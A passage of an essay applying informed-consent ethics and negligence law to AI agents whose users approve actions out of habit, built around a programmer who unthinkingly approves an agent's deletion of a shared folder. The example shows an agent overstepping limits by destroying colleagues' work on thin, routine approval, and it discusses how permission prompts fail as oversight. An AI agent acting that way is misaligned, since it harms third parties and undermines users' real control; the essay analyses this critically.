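In *Informed consent and routinisation* (2013), the medical ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm call consent routinised if a person gives or refuses it out of habit, without reflecting. They argue that habitual agreement doesn't serve the purpose of informed consent. Doctors ask for consent to give patients a chance to decide whether a treatment fits their own plans and values. A patient who agrees without reflecting hasn't used that chance, even if she is competent, well informed and under no pressure.

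Some habits apply only to identical decisions, as when a chronically ill patient agrees to the same routine blood test each time. Others spread to decisions that differ in important ways, as when a pregnant woman agrees to a series of different blood tests without considering what each is for. The programmer's habit spread this way, from approving harmless commands to approving a deletion.

Ploug and Holm looked for such habits in a survey of 1,372 internet users, most of them recruited through Facebook. Sixty percent said they didn't read the terms of use for at least two of six common types of online service, which suggests that the habit extends across different decisions. When asked why they didn't read the terms for software they installed, 72 percent said they had to read terms too often or the terms were all the same. For health websites, 40 percent gave one or both of these reasons.

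But people who don't read may still have thought about what they are doing. Ploug and Holm accept that someone may skip the terms because she has had good experiences with the company or sees little risk. Among social network users, 24 percent gave only reasons of this kind. *Participation in environmental health research by placenta donation* likewise reports interviews with women who signed consent forms unread because they trusted the researcher in front of them. The programmer might have decided after 30 careful readings that the agent was reliable. She would then be basing her later clicks on that judgment, though she would have formed it only from the kinds of command she had seen.

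Asking for consent more often would not solve the problem. In an earlier paper on Denmark's national record of patients' medicines, Ploug and Holm (2012) ranked ways of seeking consent by how much control they give patients. Asking about every entry and every use ranked highest, but they also identified routinisation as a danger. Per-action approval has the same trade-off. It gives users the most control in principle, but it also asks them to approve most often, which can make approval routine.

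### How much a person must understand

The philosophers Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich think that valid consent requires less understanding than most people suppose. The standard view in research ethics is that participants must understand everything that researchers must tell them. In a study of American cancer patients cited in *Informed Consent* (Millum and Bromwich, 2021), 29 percent wrongly believed that the treatment in their trial had already been proven the best for their cancer, and another 40 percent were unsure. If the standard view is right, a great deal of medical research violates its participants' rights.

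Millum and Bromwich argue against the standard view with two cases. Suppose an experimental drug has a risk that nobody has discovered. A volunteer who hears about the known risks can still give valid consent. Now suppose the researcher knows about the extra risk and hides it. The consent is no longer valid, although the volunteer understands as much as before. It must be invalid because the researcher controlled the decision by withholding relevant information.

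Researchers must therefore disclose what they know, have reason to think relevant, and would be expected to mention. The volunteer has to understand only three things:

- that she is giving consent
- how to give or refuse it
- what she is consenting to

The last condition requires that both sides understand the request in the same way. Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, imagine a patient, Vincent, who agrees to let a doctor take a muscle sample from his arm with a needle. He pictures the thin needle used for blood tests, but the doctor means a much larger one. If he took her to mean any medical needle, his consent covers the large one, even if its size shocks him. If he took her to mean only the thin kind and she meant only the large kind, he hasn't consented to either.

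On this account, the programmer doesn't need to reflect for her consent to be valid. If she knows that the agent wants to run the tests again, she can authorise it out of pure habit. Whether her fortieth yes is valid depends on what she thought the agent was asking. If she saw that it wanted to delete the folder from the server but didn't consider the consequences, she probably authorised the deletion. If she thought it was another test run, she didn't authorise the deletion. Ploug and Holm would object to her yes in both cases, because she didn't reflect in either.

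Even if she read every word, her consent could still be invalid if the prompt disclosed too little. Suppose the software had already found that colleagues had opened the folder that morning, but the prompt left this out. Like the researcher who hides a risk, the maker would have controlled her decision by withholding a fact she would expect to be told.

People can act innocently on invalid consent. Millum and Bromwich discuss a woman who agrees to lend her lawn blower because she mishears the request as one for her lawn mower. The borrower does nothing wrong by taking the blower, but if he had asked to keep it, she would have reason to ask for it back. Similarly, an agent's maker could say that it took the programmer's yes at face value, but it would still have reason to restore the files if it could.

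A maker that knows how people treat prompts also has a harder time claiming innocence. Anthropic's testers approved about six in seven dangerous commands. Millum and Bromwich warn that medical researchers risk invalidating consent if they keep using explanations they know people don't understand when better ones are available. They also complain that research consent forms look like online terms and conditions, which people are used to accepting at a glance. A deletion request that appears in the same box as 39 harmless requests has much the same fault.

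Valid consent doesn't always make it right to go ahead. In another example from Millum and Bromwich, Billy stares out of the window while a doctor explains an operation to implant a device in his brain, then barely skims the form. He may understand enough to consent, but they think it would be wrong to enrol him without checking that he understands the risks. Researchers have a duty to help people decide well, and it becomes more demanding as the stakes rise.

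### A weak licence with four duties

Courts would struggle to find out what the programmer was thinking when she clicked. Solove's proposal for murky consent avoids the question. The law would accept that most privacy consent is doubtful and let it authorise only a limited use of data, subject to four duties. He confines the argument to privacy, so the last column of this table extends it to agents.

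| Duty | What Solove asks of companies that handle data | What it might ask of an agent's maker |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain consent appropriately | Use stricter methods as the risk rises, and no trickery | Let routine commands run, but make the user stop and look before a shared folder is deleted |
| Respect reasonable expectations | Don't use data in ways people wouldn't reasonably expect | Don't treat "tidy up" as permission to destroy colleagues' work |
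| Be loyal | Put people's interests before the company's | Don't design prompts to win quick approvals, or use the contract to shift every loss to the user |
| Avoid unreasonable risk | Don't rely on consent to risks that the benefits can't justify | Keep a recoverable copy of deleted files where possible |

The duty to obtain consent appropriately doesn't require asking more often. Solove argues that making people consent to everything trivialises consent, and he would accept notice-and-choice where the risk is low. He would reserve pop-up warnings and enforced pauses for high-risk decisions. Forty identical prompts for commands of very different risk would therefore breach the duty.

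A duty of loyalty would also affect the contract the programmer accepted at the start. Solove would invalidate clauses in which people give up their right to sue, because those clauses benefit only the company. A clause making her pay for every mistake she approved might be invalid for the same reason.

To explain unreasonable risk, he says people can accept the dangers of firefighting or unhealthy food, but can't consent to those of flammable products or tainted food. A high risk may be reasonable if it brings a large benefit. Deleting the only copy of a folder has almost no benefit if keeping a copy for a month would cost a few cents. This duty also covers harm to society, so it gives some weight to people who never consented, such as the programmer's colleagues.

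Under Solove's duties, her approval would allow the agent to tidy the project but would not authorise the deletion, whether or not she had read the prompt. Blanket assent leads to much the same result, but Solove's duties would also require the agent's maker to prevent the problem.

Solove wants companies to stay unsure whether their licence to use data is valid, so that they handle the data cautiously. With agents, this uncertainty could backfire, because makers might add prompts to collect more evidence of approval. To prevent this, regulators and courts would have to count needless prompts against the maker.

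### Whose judgment counts?

These duties let judges and regulators decide what the programmer could reasonably expect and which risks were worth taking. Suppose another programmer really wants the shared folder deleted, because its reports are out of date and keep misleading people. If the maker blocked the deletion for fear of liability, it would be overriding a competent adult's decision, which is the paternalist half of Solove's consent dilemma.

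Solove replies that people would still have plenty of room to make their own choices, including foolish ones. Safety regulators already keep some cars and medicines off the market but let people choose among the rest. He also suggests that the duties would not take much control away, because people have little real control over their data now. A company that wanted to go beyond reasonable expectations could still seek actual consent, although he thinks it would be hard to get.

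Actual consent is much easier to get for one deletion than for years of data processing. The second programmer could type "delete the shared reports folder, nobody needs it", leaving little doubt about what she wanted. Solove's reply therefore works better for agents than for privacy, at least where the duty concerns reasonable expectations. It works less well where the duty concerns unreasonable risk, because that duty can override even clear, considered consent. The agent could usually protect her by keeping a copy without frustrating her, but not if she wanted to destroy a confidential file permanently.

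Solove's duty also requires someone to guess what a reasonable person would expect, much as an automated reviewer guesses what a user would allow. But the reviewer may use its guess to act without asking. Under Solove's duty, the guess limits what a company can do after someone has said yes, so a mistake may block something useful but can't create a permission that nobody gave.

### Who answers for the lost files?

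The programmer's approval can't settle her colleagues' claims. Millum and Bromwich define valid consent as waiving one's own rights, and her colleagues hadn't waived theirs. If her employer had let her delete shared files, she was deciding on its behalf. If it hadn't, the agent should not have been able to delete them either. Vaibhav Antil, who runs the privacy company Privado, similarly argues in ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* that an assistant shouldn't be able to change settings that its user can't.

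A logged approval is useful evidence in a dispute between the user and the maker, but it doesn't settle the dispute. ITPro reports that most systems can prove who had permission to ask an agent to act, but not why the agent acted as it did. A log could also count against the maker. If it shows 40 approvals in an afternoon, the last of them given within a second, the maker could have seen that the user had probably stopped reading.

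Jenkins and colleagues argue that to oversee a system effectively, a person needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for reporting and repairing mistakes. The programmer could have refused, and perhaps she had the authority to decide. But the prompt left out the facts that mattered, and she had no way to get the folder back, so it would be unfair to treat her click as proper supervision of the deletion.

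A classic American test for negligence, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, helps to compare her carelessness with the maker's. Someone is careless to omit a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the chance of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. In the earlier example, where one request in 5,000 was harmful and cost $200, reading each request cost more than it saved, so by this test the programmer isn't careless to skip a typical prompt. But suppose a prompt clearly announces that it will delete shared files, and one such deletion in 50 destroys $5,000 worth of work. The expected loss is $100, and she should read it.

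The maker's position is different because one precaution can protect every user. Suppose its users answer ten million ordinary prompts a year at the same rate of harm. The annual loss is

10,000,000 × (1 / 5,000) × $200 = $400,000

If the maker could prevent half of this harm by spending $100,000 on a check for risky deletions, it would be careless not to build one. So a user can be excused for not reading the prompts, and the maker can still be at fault. A clear, rare warning shifts more of the blame to the user, because she has the information and a good reason to read it.

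European law already gives makers some responsibility. Jenkins and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires the designers of high-risk systems to make effective human oversight possible, and that the revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product whose maker can be liable without being at fault. But an agent that tidies a team's files would not normally count as high-risk. The directive doesn't cover the loss of data used for professional purposes, so it would not help the programmer's colleagues. It could help a family whose photos a defective agent deleted, and the maker could not use its terms of service to escape this liability.

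Jenkins and colleagues see a further problem in the number of companies that contribute to one agent. The model, the software that runs it and the tools it uses may all come from different suppliers, and another company may hold the log needed to explain a mistake. They want each supplier's duties to monitor, intervene and compensate to be clear in advance. According to ITPro, new British guidance covers part of this by setting out how to prove who delegated authority, what they delegated and when. California now requires businesses that use AI for significant decisions about consumers to give notice, an opt-out and an explanation on request. Neither the British guidance nor California's rules settle who pays when a user approves a deletion without reading the request.
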